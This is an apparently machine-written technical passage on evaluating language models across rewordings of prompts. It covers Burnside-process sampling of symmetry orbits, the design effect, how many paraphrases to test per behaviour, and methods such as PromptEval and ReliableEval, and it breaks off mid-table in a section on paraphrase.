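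Another option is to keep every draw and weight it by 1 divided by the size of its orbit. With the eight prompts, 100 weighted draws are equivalent to about 75 evenly sampled ones, by the formula for effective sample size given earlier, while rejection leaves only 50. But rejection happens before the model is run, so the rejected draws don't need to be run or graded. If running and grading the model takes most of the resources, rejection is more efficient, because it gives an effective sample size of 50 from 50 tests, compared with about 75 from 100.

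Rejection works best when most orbits are nearly as large as the group, which is the maximum possible size. One way to check this is to divide the average orbit size by the group size. Here the average orbit has two prompts and the group has six reorderings, so the ratio is a third. Goldberg and Jerrum describe an efficient sampling method by Wormald for cases where this ratio is high. That method doesn't extend to very low ratios, but another approach does.

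### The Burnside process

That approach is the *Burnside process*, which Mark Jerrum introduced in 1993. It is a Markov chain, meaning a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. From the current prompt, each step works as follows:

1. Choose at random one of the rewritings that leave the current prompt unchanged.
2. Choose at random one of the prompts that this rewriting leaves unchanged, and move to it.

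Suppose the chain starts at FFF. All six reorderings leave FFF unchanged, so each has a probability of 1/6. If the choice is to do nothing, the chain moves to any of the eight prompts. If it is one of the three swaps, the chain moves to one of four prompts, one from each orbit. If it is one of the two rotations, the chain moves to FFF or TTT. The probability of being at "all false" after one step is therefore

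1/6 × 1/8 + 3/6 × 1/4 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 5/16

and the probability of being in the "one true" orbit is

1/6 × 3/8 + 3/6 × 1/4 + 2/6 × 0 = 3/16

By symmetry, "two true" also has a probability of 3/16 and "all true" has 5/16. Repeating the calculation shows how quickly the orbits even out:

| Steps from FFF | All false | One true | Two true | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 31.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 31.25% |
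| 2 | 26.56% | 23.44% | 23.44% | 26.56% |
| 3 | 25.39% | 24.61% | 24.61% | 25.39% |

With each step after the first, the gap to 25% shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. The tester never has to list the orbits or work out their sizes, and doesn't run the model until the chain has produced a prompt to test.

### Why the orbits become equally likely

The eight prompts and six reorderings can be drawn as a network, with a line joining a prompt to a reordering if the reordering leaves the prompt unchanged. This gives 24 lines. One step of the Burnside process is two steps of a random walk on this network, from a prompt to a reordering and then to a prompt, possibly the same one.

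In the long run, a random walk on a network uses every line equally often. Of the time it spends at prompts, the share at each prompt is therefore proportional to the number of lines there. FFF has six of the 24 lines, so its share is 1/4. TFF has two, so its share is 1/12, and the three prompts in its orbit together have a share of 1/4.

The same argument works for any finite group. The number of lines at a prompt is the size of its stabiliser, which equals |G| divided by the size of its orbit, so the lines in every orbit add up to |G|. The chain can't get trapped, because doing nothing leaves every prompt unchanged, which lets the chain go from any prompt to any other in one step. *Limit profiles and cutoff for the Burnside process on Sylow double cosets* (Howes, 2025) gives this proof.

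Feng (2025), in *The Dual Burnside Process*, proves it with a short piece of algebra. The probability of moving from x to y in one step is

K(x, y) = (1 / |Gₓ|) × Σ 1 / |X_g|

where the sum runs over the rewritings g that leave both x and y unchanged, and X_g is the set of prompts that g leaves unchanged. Multiplying by |Gₓ| leaves only the sum, which is the same if x and y change places. If each prompt's probability is proportional to the size of its stabiliser, movement from x to y therefore exactly balances movement from y to x, and the probabilities stay as they are.

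A tester who wants unequal weights can also use a Markov chain. *Analysis of a twisted Bose-Einstein Markov chain with applications to sampling Catalan structures* (2026) describes "twisted" versions of the process, which have adjustable long-run probabilities.

### How many steps it takes

The *mixing time* is the number of steps the chain takes to get close enough to its long-run probabilities. The usual measure of closeness is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. After one step from FFF, the probability that all the premises match is 62.5%, compared with 50% in the long run, so the distance is 12.5 percentage points.

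This measure bounds the error in the failure rate. If the distance is 1%, the expected failure rate on the sampled prompts is off by at most one percentage point.

For lists of true-or-false premises, Diaconis and Zhong (2020) proved in *Hahn polynomials and the Burnside process* that after l steps from a list whose values are all the same, the distance is between ¼ × (¼)ˡ and 4 × (¼)ˡ. This holds for a list of any length, so five steps from such a start bring the distance below 0.4%. For any other start, David Aldous had earlier shown that the distance is at most n × (½)ˡ for n premises, so with 20 premises, 11 steps are enough to get below 1%.

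Diaconis and colleagues found that many more steps can be needed under *chi-square distance*, a measure that gives extra weight to errors in the probabilities of unlikely prompts. From most starting points, the number needed is about 0.35 × n / ln n, or about 50 steps for 1,000 premises, whereas Aldous's bound guarantees a total variation distance below 1% after 17 steps. Someone estimating a failure rate can usually ignore the larger figure, since it matters mainly when every individual prompt needs nearly the right probability.

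Consecutive prompts from the chain are also related, so they are less informative than independent draws. For true-or-false lists, the results of Diaconis and colleagues imply that the correlation between results shrinks at least fourfold with each step. Over a long run, the variance of the estimated failure rate is then at most 5/3 of what independent draws would give, so 500 consecutive prompts are at least as informative as 300 independent ones. If running the model is expensive, the tester can run it on only every fifth prompt, which makes the effect of correlation almost zero.

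### Contingency tables, orbit counts and the dual process

Much recent work concerns larger problems. Diaconis and Howes applied the process to contingency tables, which count people by two characteristics, such as eye colour and hair colour. Each table with given row and column totals corresponds to one orbit of a group that shuffles people within categories. Their program stores the table instead of a list of people and moves directly from one table to the next, so the time per step grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of people rather than with the number itself.

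They tested it on a table of 592 people, to estimate what share of all tables with the same totals show a stronger association between eye and hair colour. The median estimate from five runs was 0.1534, close to the 0.154 that Diaconis and Anil Gangolli got in 1995 with a different Markov chain. Each run took two million steps after a warm-up of 10,000, and the five runs took about an hour in total on a personal computer.

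Diaconis and Zhong's method for counting orbits compares a problem with a slightly smaller one. Suppose the chain on three premises has settled, and let m be the number of premises, including the last, that have the same value as the last. The average of 3 / (2m) equals the number of orbits for two premises divided by the number for three. All three premises match half the time, which makes 3 / (2m) equal to 1/2, and the rest of the time it averages 1. The overall average is therefore 3/4. Two premises have three orbits, so three premises have 3 / (3/4) = 4.

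For a longer list, the program estimates one such ratio for each added item and multiplies the ratios. Diaconis and Zhong tried this on lists of 20 items with up to 20 possible values each, and the estimates closely matched the true counts. With ten possible values, the 10²⁰ lists fall into 10,015,005 orbits. Diaconis and Zhong also estimated orbit counts for a family of matrix groups up to size 32, although exact counts were available only up to size 16.

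Feng studied the *dual process*, which makes the two choices in reverse order and moves from one rewriting to another. The mixing times of the two versions differ by at most one step, but the dual can have far fewer states. Suppose a prompt has ten places, each filled with one of three variable names, and the group renames the variables. There are 59,049 prompts but only six renamings. The two that rotate all three names leave no prompt unchanged, so the dual process has four states. Having so few states makes it much easier to analyse how fast the original process converges. A tester who runs the dual can get a prompt by choosing one that the final rewriting leaves unchanged.

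### Slow cases

These good results don't extend to every group. Goldberg and Jerrum constructed groups for which the mixing time grows faster than any power of the number of positions being rearranged. They showed that the Burnside process on these groups behaves like a known simulation of a physical system in which each site of a network has one of three colours.

In the hard cases, the simulation has two typical kinds of state, one where the colours are equally common and one where a single colour covers about two-thirds of the main sites. Moving between them is so unlikely that the simulation stays in the kind it started in for an enormous number of steps. A tester watching it would still see plenty of movement and might wrongly conclude that it had settled. Comparing several runs would expose the problem only if they started in different kinds of state.

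Diaconis and Howes found a simpler case of slow sampling in integer partitions, which are the ways to write a whole number n as a sum. If n is prime and the chain reaches the sum with the single part n, it stays there with probability 1 − 1/n at each step. For a prime near a million, leaving takes about a million steps on average. They fixed this by redrawing the sum between steps as rows of dots and reading off the columns, which turns 4 + 1 into 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. A single part of size n becomes n parts of size 1, so the chain no longer gets stuck. In their simulations, the chain then settled in fewer than 30 steps for numbers up to 100 million, but they have not proved that it always will.

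Experiments usually suggest that the Burnside process is fast, but proofs are much rarer. *Schur–Weyl duality for diagonalizing a Markov chain on the hypercube* (2025) makes this point about several very large examples. Howes worked out how the chain's distance from its stationary distribution shrinks for one family of groups acting on the orderings of p × k items, where p is prime and k is smaller than p. When both are large, the chain takes about p × ln k steps to get close to that distribution from the worst start, or about 395 steps if p is 101 and k is 50. From the most common kind of orbit, a single step is nearly enough. Howes describes the mixing time in general as an open problem.

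### What the tester has to be able to compute

Each step randomly chooses a rewriting from the stabiliser, then a prompt that this rewriting leaves unchanged. Both choices are easy for lists of premises. The program chooses the rewriting by shuffling the true premises among their own positions and the false ones among theirs. It then splits this reordering into cycles, which are sets of positions whose contents move round in a loop. To choose the new prompt, it picks true or false at random for each cycle and gives that value to every position in the cycle. In a list of three premises, a swap of the first two has two cycles, so two coin tosses decide the new prompt.

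Choosing from the stabiliser is often the harder part. For graphs, the stabiliser consists of the ways to relabel the nodes without changing which pairs are connected. Goldberg and Jerrum note that, for permutation groups in general, choosing from the stabiliser is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Existing software often does this well in practice, and Holtzen and colleagues used it to run the Burnside process on their networks. Diaconis and Howes report that Laurent Bartholdi and Diaconis sampled unlabelled trees with 10,000 nodes, and that the chain appeared to settle in 30 steps.

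The collection of prompts also has to include every rewriting of each prompt. If a test set contains TFF but not FTF, the group doesn't act on it, and the process may choose a prompt that isn't in the set. Testers can avoid this by generating prompts from a template instead of sampling from a fixed list.

None of this is necessary when every rewriting, except the one that does nothing, changes every prompt. Every stabiliser then has one member and every orbit has |G| prompts, so drawing prompts uniformly also draws orbits uniformly. The Burnside process gives the same result, because its first step can only choose the rewriting that does nothing, and its second step then chooses uniformly from all prompts.

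### Prompt families with exact symmetries

| Prompt family | Rewriting | Effect on the correct response | Prompts with smaller orbits | When the symmetry fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reorder the options | The letter moves with its content | Those with repeated options | An option refers to another by its letter or position |
| Graph problems | Relabel the nodes | Any node in the answer gets its new label | Symmetrical graphs, such as rings and stars | The labels carry information, such as the names of real cities |
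| Algebra and computer code | Rename the variables | Any variable in the answer gets its new name | Those with fewer variables | A name has a fixed meaning, such as π, or is already in use |
| Logic problems | Reorder the premises | None | Those with repeated premises | A premise says "the previous statement", or the order shows what happened first |

When the correct response changes, the grading program has to apply the same change to the reference answer.

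Orbit sizes for multiple-choice questions often differ because the questions have different numbers of options, and rarely because an option is repeated. Three options can be ordered in six ways, and five options in 120. If a test has 50 questions of each kind and includes every order, the five-option questions make up 95% of the texts. The easy solution is to choose a question first and then one of its orders.

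Graph problems with three nodes have the same structure as the three premises. Each of the three possible connections is present or absent, which gives eight labelled graphs in four orbits of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1. The bias mostly disappears for larger random graphs, because few of them have any symmetry. With ten nodes, the average orbit is already 81% of the maximum size. But testers often choose neat graphs for their prompts, which are the symmetrical ones. With ten nodes, a simple path has 1,814,400 labelled versions, a star has ten, and a graph with every possible connection has one.

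Variable names can produce a large bias even in simple prompts. Suppose a tester generates algebra questions by putting a random letter into each of the three places in a + b × c. There are 17,576 prompts but only five patterns of matching letters. In 89% of the prompts all three letters differ, and in 0.15% all three are the same. If the model makes mistakes on expressions like x + x × x, a random sample of 100 prompts will probably contain no such expressions, whereas a sample spread evenly across the five patterns would contain about 20. The tester can sample evenly by choosing a pattern first and then assigning different letters to its variables.

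For this symmetry, the Burnside process is unnecessary when there are few enough patterns to list, but the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of places. *Mixing times of a Burnside process Markov chain on set partitions* (2022) analyses how quickly the process converges in this setting. According to Feng, the distance after t steps is at most n × (1 − 1/(2k))ᵗ for n places and k names, if k is at least n. With five places and 26 letters, about 320 steps guarantee a distance below 1%.

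Premises in real logic problems are usually different sentences, so every reordering produces a new text. A problem with five premises then has 120 versions, and any two problems with the same number of premises have orbits of the same size. The three-premise example is an exception only because its premises are interchangeable apart from being true or false.

Testers can also combine symmetries. A multiple-choice algebra question with four options and two variables can have as many as 24 × 650 = 15,600 versions, all with the same correct answer up to relabelling. A model's answers may still vary among them, and testers can rarely run them all.

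## How many rewordings of each prompt to test

A budget of 1,000 tests can cover 1,000 behaviours in one wording each, or 200 behaviours in five wordings each. Both plans estimate the same behaviour-weighted rate if the tester draws the behaviours and the wordings at random. The plan with 1,000 behaviours is usually more precise. But it can't show how much a system's results depend on wording, and it may cost more, because somebody has to write a grading rule for every new behaviour.

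### Variance between and within behaviours

Let p be a behaviour's orbit average, the share of its wordings on which the system fails, and let F be the average of p over all behaviours. If we pick a behaviour at random and then one of its wordings, the result is a failure with probability F, so its variance is F(1 − F). That variance has two parts:

F(1 − F) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

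The variance of p is the variance between orbits, which comes from some behaviours being harder than others. The average of p(1 − p) is the variance within orbits, which comes from a system passing on one wording of a request and failing on another. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove a general version of this split for any quantity measured on data with an exact symmetry. They use it to explain why training a model on transformed copies of its data helps. Averaging over an orbit leaves the mean unchanged and removes the variance within orbits, but they also show that it adds a bias when the symmetry is only approximate.

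Suppose a system has 1,000 behaviours. It fails on every wording for 28 of them, on half the wordings for 144, and on none for the other 828. Its failure rate is (28 + 72) / 1,000 = 10%, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Results differ between wordings only for the 144 mixed behaviours, which contribute 0.144 × 0.25 = 0.036. The remaining 0.054 is variance between behaviours.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between behaviours. Here it is 0.054 / 0.09 = 0.6. It is also the correlation between the results of two random wordings of the same behaviour. If this system fails on one wording, it fails on another wording of the same behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 10% for a wording of an unrelated behaviour.

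### The design effect

With k behaviours and m wordings of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / m) / k

More wordings shrink only the part within orbits. More behaviours shrink both parts. In terms of ρ, the same variance is

F(1 − F) / (k × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The fraction is the variance we would get from k × m unrelated tests. The factor in square brackets, the *design effect*, is how much the correlation between wordings inflates that variance.

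With 200 behaviours, five wordings each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 tests therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 / 3.4 = 294 independent tests. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.75 percentage points. A tester who treated the tests as independent would report 0.95 points, and their confidence interval would be little more than half as wide as it should be.

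| Wordings of each of 200 behaviours | Tests | Worth this many unrelated tests | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 294 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 323 | 1.67 |
| No limit | No limit | 333 | 1.64 |

Testing 20 wordings of each prompt instead of one takes 20 times as many tests but cuts the standard error by only about a fifth. However many rewordings are tested, 200 behaviours can't give a more precise estimate than 200 / ρ unrelated tests would.

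The tester can calculate a valid standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the results within each behaviour, then dividing the standard deviation of those 200 averages by √200. Averaging within behaviours also gives each behaviour equal weight when some have fewer wordings, for example because a reviewer rejected faulty paraphrases.

All this assumes that the 200 behaviours are a sample from a larger population. If they are the complete list the tester cares about, only the variance within orbits contributes to the standard error, which is √(0.036 / 1,000), or 0.6 points, with five wordings per behaviour and 1.34 points with one. The tester has no further behaviours to add, so only extra wordings can improve the estimate.

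### Choosing the number of wordings

When more behaviours are available, the best m depends on r, the cost of setting up a new behaviour divided by the cost of one test. Setting up a behaviour includes thinking of the request, agreeing on the grading rule and finding a reference answer. A test includes producing a wording, checking it, running the system and grading the reply.

Each behaviour then costs as much as r + m tests, so a fixed budget covers a number of behaviours proportional to 1 / (r + m). The variance is proportional to

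(r + m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on m, which are mρ and r(1 − ρ) / m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √(r × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

The answer is rarely a whole number, but there is an exact rule for choosing one. Going from m wordings to m + 1 is worthwhile only if r(1 − ρ) / ρ is greater than m(m + 1), so one wording per behaviour is best when r(1 − ρ) / ρ is 2 or less. At ρ = 0.6, this holds as long as setting up a behaviour costs no more than three tests.

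| Cost of a new behaviour, in tests | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose an expert charges $20 to set up a behaviour, each test costs $2, and the budget is $5,200. With ρ = 0.6, the best plan is to test three wordings of each of 200 behaviours, which gives a standard error of 1.82 points. The standard error is 1.95 with one wording of each of 236 behaviours, 1.88 with five wordings of each of 173, and 2.10 with ten wordings of each of 130. The differences are small, so a rough guess at ρ is usually good enough.

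If a program can generate new behaviours from a template with almost no extra work, testing one wording of each gives the best estimate of the failure rate, however sensitive the system is to wording. That wording should be chosen at random, because the version a benchmark published may be systematically easier than its paraphrases, and adding behaviours doesn't remove that error.

### Estimating the correlation from pairs

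A small pilot with two wordings of each behaviour is enough for a first estimate of ρ. If D is the share of behaviours on which the two results differ, then

ρ = 1 − D / (2F(1 − F))

In the example, 7.2% of pairs would disagree on average, so ρ = 1 − 0.072 / 0.18 = 0.6. A pilot of 200 pairs would give only a rough estimate of ρ, anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that fill in blanked-out text in a flexible order instead of always writing from left to right. They gave each model pairs of equivalent problems, such as a mathematics question before and after renaming its variables. Applying the formula to their results gives a ρ of 0.53 to 0.58 for three of the models on mathematics. It gives 0.30 to 0.43 for four models on filling gaps in computer code, where the changes included swapping two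 independent lines. A tester with similar code tasks would therefore want somewhat more wordings per behaviour than one with similar mathematics questions.

Sensitivity also varies within one kind of task. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to count the connections in a graph. They rewrote each problem by renumbering the nodes and shuffling the list of connections, neither of which changes the count. Across 16 rewritings, the model's answer changed for 12% of graphs with eight nodes and 94% of graphs with 24 nodes. When they instead shuffled the worked examples shown before a film review, the same model's verdict on the review changed in only 6% to 8% of cases. A value of ρ from one test can therefore be badly wrong for another.

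### Average, worst and best wording

Besides the mean failure rate across several wordings, a tester can usefully report the share of behaviours that pass with every wording or the share that pass with at least one. The following three systems all have a 10% failure rate.

| System with 1,000 behaviours | ρ | Pass at every wording | Pass at some wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 behaviours fail at every wording | 1 | 90% | 90% |
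| 28 fail at every wording and 144 at half of them | 0.6 | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Every behaviour fails at one wording in ten | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The average across wordings is the right measure for forecasting failures over many differently worded requests. The share of prompts that pass with every wording is more relevant if an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, or if two customers with the same problem must get the same answer. The share that pass with at least one wording shows how much better wording might help.

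These two shares are harder to estimate than the average because their estimates depend on how many wordings the tester tries. In the last system in the table, no behaviour passes at every wording, but 0.9⁵ = 59% would pass a test with m = 5. A behaviour that fails at 1% of its wordings has a 95% chance of passing five random ones and a 37% chance of passing 100. Two published figures for "passes at every wording" are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of wordings and produced them in the same way.

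The best-wording share has the opposite problem, because luck raises it. Someone who makes 16 independent random guesses at each four-option question will get at least one right on 99% of the questions. Researchers who treat success on at least one wording as evidence of hidden knowledge first need to rule out guessing.

Hong and colleagues show how the average can hide changes in both directions. Renaming the variables in mathematics problems raised the accuracy of one model, LLaDA-8B, from 28.5% to 30.2%. After the renaming, the model failed 8.1% of the problems that it had previously solved and solved 9.8% that it had previously failed, with both percentages taken over all the problems. The average rose by only the difference, 1.7 points, whereas the gap between the best-wording and worst-wording shares is the sum, 17.9 points.

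They also tested the models on Sudoku boards in all eight rotations and reflections, which change the correct answer in the same way as the board. On boards with 32 cells to fill in, the model Dream-7B was right in 68.0% of views on average. It solved 98.9% of the boards in at least one view and 17.4% in all eight. Some of that gap would arise by chance. If the eight results for each board had been independent, each with a 68% chance of success, only 4.6% of boards would have passed in all eight. The model's successes therefore cluster on some boards, but it still failed at least one view of most boards.

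If a system's answers vary from run to run, some apparent differences between wordings are only noise. If a system passes half the time on each of two wordings, single runs of the two will give different results half the time. Hong and colleagues remove this noise by running every wording in at least two separate rounds. For each wording, they subtract the round's average from the wording's result in that round, then multiply the differences from two different rounds. Noise that is independent between rounds cancels out on average, while a real difference between wordings appears in both rounds and remains. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the spread over wordings. This estimate can be negative for a single problem, and the tester has to keep the negative values because dropping them would bias the result upwards.

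### Stable averages and unstable answers

Ordinary paraphrases can also change many individual answers while barely moving the average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, that a model judged to ask something else, or that failed a two-way entailment test. They turned off random sampling in the models' replies, so the changes in answers came from the wording.

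Average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and when the researchers took its most common result across the wordings of each question. The result on the original wording differed from the most common one for 23% of the questions, but the losses and gains happened to cancel exactly.

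Larger models were more consistent, but GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting results on 15% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, did so on 48%.

The conflict figures for factual questions count "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" as three different results. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen-3 1.7B gave conflicting results on 47% of questions but was right only about 1% of the time, so most of those conflicts were probably between a wrong answer and no answer. If both counted as failures, the measured effect of wording would be much smaller.

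In some cases, the small changes in average accuracy were also consistently in one direction. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with five paraphrases per question. Scores again fell significantly, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The models may have seen the published wordings in training, or some of the paraphrases may be harder or faulty. Whatever the cause, testing only the published wording can be adequate for ranking models and still underestimate their failure rates.

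Rewording a prompt can change few results when a system nearly always fails. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models use stored memories about a user. On samples designed to lead a model to agree with the user's beliefs, the median failure rate was 97%. At that rate, two random wordings of one sample can give different results at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of the time. On samples where a memory from one area of life could leak into an unrelated answer, the median was 53%, so two wordings could give different results up to half the time. The paper's robustness checks include paraphrasing, which is a much more demanding check for the leakage samples.

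PersistBench also differs from a random sample because its prompts were selected for producing failures. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. Testers who select a wording because it produces failures should expect somewhat fewer failures from a fresh wording of the same request.

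### Templates shared by every question

Benchmarks often put every question into the same *template*, the instructions, labels and punctuation around the question. This creates a correlation that the design effect above doesn't include. If a template makes a model do badly, it does so on all the questions, so adding questions doesn't reduce the error.

Suppose a model's score varies between templates with a standard deviation of three points. A test that uses one random template has a standard error of at least three points, even with a million questions. If the tester instead draws a new template at random for each of 1,000 questions, the contribution of the templates falls to about 3 / √1,000, or 0.1 points. When the aim is a single average, mixing templates therefore improves precision without requiring more tests.

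Some testers want the whole spread of scores across templates. The 5th percentile, for instance, is a rough guide to the score a user would get if their way of writing prompts happened to work badly. Running 100 templates on every question takes 100 times as many runs as using one template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, presents PromptEval, a method that estimates the spread from a small fraction of those runs.

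In its simplest form, PromptEval gives each template i a number θᵢ for how helpful it is and each question j a number βⱼ for how difficult it is. The chance of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of students. The tester runs a small number of template-question pairs. For each pair, the program picks a template with the fewest tests so far, then a question with the fewest tests among those not yet run with that template. The program then fits θ and β to the results, predicts the results for the remaining pairs, and combines the real and predicted results into a score for each template.

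For example, suppose a subject has 246 questions and 100 templates, and the budget is 200 tests, so each template gets only two questions. If the AI answers both correctly, the plain average for that template is 100%. If the fitted model predicts 70% accuracy on the other 244 questions, the combined estimate is (2 + 244 × 0.70) / 246 = 70.2%, which is far more believable.

On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates with about as many tests as two ordinary evaluations. Extreme percentiles took more tests to estimate than the median. They also tested 15 open models on every question with every template. Averaged over all subjects, the choice of template made a fairly small difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was around ten points for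 most models.

PromptEval's main restriction is that its Rasch model gives each template one number for all questions, so it can't represent a wording that ruins one question and helps another. Faghih and colleagues found this pattern with paraphrases. More elaborate versions of PromptEval describe the templates in more detail but still give each template the same effect on every question. PromptEval therefore suits estimating the spread of scores across shared templates, but it doesn't replace testing several rewordings of each question.

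ReliableEval, from Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, addresses a simpler question, which is how many random variations of the prompts are enough. It makes no assumption about which variations help which questions, and it works with any scoring method. The tester starts by choosing an acceptable error, for which Lior and colleagues suggest one percentage point with 90% confidence. The remaining steps are:

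1. Define the permitted variations, such as different instructions, answer labels and spacing.
2. Run one fairly cheap reference model on 100 random variations, and treat its mean and variance over all 100 as the truth.
3. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n variations and measure how far their means and variances are from those of the full 100.
4. Choose the smallest n at which 95% of the subsets are close enough, and test every other model on n variations.

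Lior and colleagues tried this with five leading models of the time on three benchmarks. The required n depended on both the benchmark and the model, so the n found on one reference model is only a guide for the others. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variations as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests a small model can be used to estimate a safe n for a bigger one.

Treating the average over 100 variations as the true average makes n somewhat too small, because a subset that includes many of those 100 can't have an average far from theirs. Suppose scores vary between variations with a standard deviation of three points. By the usual formula for sampling without repeats, the recipe would stop at about 26 variations, but about 35 are needed to get within one point of the average over an unlimited set.

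### What repeated runs cannot reveal

Rerunning the same wording is easier than producing a new one, but it gives different information. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no number of runs of one wording can replace testing the others. They compare two hypothetical models that behave identically on the original prompt but differently on every rewording of it.

Suppose two models always pass a multiple-choice question when its options are in their original order, which is one of 24 possible orders. The first model also passes on the remaining 23, so its orbit average, the failure rate across all 24 orders, is 0%. The second fails on all 23, so its orbit average is about 96%. Running the original order a million times would not distinguish the two models, but testing one other order would, though subtler differences take more tests.

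The theorem concerns the worst case, but using more wordings also improved accuracy in the experiments. Tahmasebi and Weber had Qwen2.5-7B count the connections in each 24-node graph 16 times and took the most common count as the answer. When all 16 runs used one wording, the answer was correct for 82% of the graphs. Accuracy rose to 91% with four runs at each of four wordings, and to 93% with one run at each of 16 wordings.

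When measuring a failure rate, using each run on a new wording is never worse on average than repeating an old one, provided the new wording takes no more effort. Repeats reduce only the random variation between runs, while new wordings also reduce the variation between wordings. Repeats are still needed to separate these two kinds of variation, as in the method of Hong and colleagues.

The average, worst-wording and best-wording measures can differ widely, as the answers to single wordings on these graphs show. The model was right on all 16 rewritings for 6% of the graphs, on a random rewriting 38% of the time, and on at least one rewriting for 93% of the graphs. A benchmark with one random wording per graph would give an accuracy of about 38%. That is correct as an average but doesn't describe most of the graphs, because the model solved 87% of them in some wordings and not in others. These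 figures are compatible with a ρ as low as 0.14.

### One set of rewritings for every model

An exact symmetry can have too many rewritings to test them all. For example, the nodes of a 20-node graph can be numbered in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that a random sample of rewritings can stand in for the full set, and that the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of the total number of rewritings.

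More exactly, let |G| be the number of rewritings in the group, and draw m of them at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error from using only those m is at most

(8/3) × √(ln(|G| / δ) / m)

times the standard deviation of the model's results over the orbit. The error here is a root mean square over all the wordings from which the tester might have started. The strength of the result is that a single draw works for every model, every prompt and every method of scoring simultaneously, including models that don't exist yet. A group that publishes a benchmark could fix one set of rewritings and know that no model has a pattern of failures that the set badly misjudges on average.

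They also show that the logarithm is unavoidable for some groups. Suppose a problem has two statements, each of which can be written as "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", giving four versions. The tester picks a single rewriting, which switches both statements. A model that fails only when one statement uses "taller" and the other uses "shorter" will pass before and after the switch if the statements matched at the start, and fail both times if they didn't. The tester would conclude that its failure rate is 0% or 100%, when it is 50%. With n such statements, fewer than n rewritings will always miss some pattern of this kind.

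This guarantee is much stronger than a tester needs to estimate one failure rate, and it takes correspondingly more rewritings. For the graph with 20 nodes, the formula requires about 1,290 rewritings to bring the error down to half the standard deviation over the orbit, with 95% probability. For a question with four options it requires 176, far more than necessary, because the options have only 24 possible orders and the tester could run them all.

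Estimating the average for one model on one prompt is an ordinary sampling problem. The typical error from m independent random rewritings is the standard deviation across all possible rewritings divided by √m, whether there are a hundred of them or 10¹⁸. Four rewritings give a typical error of half the standard deviation, and about 16 keep the error within that amount with 95% confidence. Tahmasebi and Weber note that the logarithm can be absent from this simpler problem.

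Their measurements suggest that real models are closer to the simple case. They used one shared set of rewritings for graphs of 8 to 32 nodes, and the logarithm of the group size rose from about 25 to more than 300 over that range. The error stayed within about 10% of the standard deviation divided by √m for every graph size, task and scoring method, so the number of rewritings needed for a given precision didn't grow with the group.

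When comparing models, it helps to give them all the same rewritings, because differences in luck then largely cancel. To estimate a failure rate over many behaviours, though, the tester should draw new rewritings for each behaviour. If every question in a test puts the correct answer in position A, for example, a model that favours A will look good on all of them, and adding questions won't correct the error. Tahmasebi and Weber do both in their main experiments, drawing separate rewritings for each problem and giving the same ones to every model.

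## Why paraphrase is not an exact symmetry

Renumbering the nodes of a graph can't change how many connections it has, so nobody has to check the result. But testers mostly want to know about wordings that users might choose, and no fixed rule produces all the ways of asking where a parcel is. So they often have a language model paraphrase each prompt and treat the results as if they were an orbit. Paraphrase is an *approximate symmetry*, a family of rewritings that usually preserves what a prompt asks. *Drift* is the share of rewritten prompts that no longer ask what the original asked.

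### Quasi-paraphrase

Linguists don't generally expect paraphrases to mean exactly the same thing. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the term *quasi-paraphrases* for texts that "convey approximately the same meaning using different words". Bhagat and Hovy deliberately ignore fine differences in connotation, certainty and the speaker's attitude. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, and had two annotators judge ten examples of each.

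| Operation | Example | Judged a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out repeated words | "Chris can run fast, too" → "Chris can, too" | 100% |
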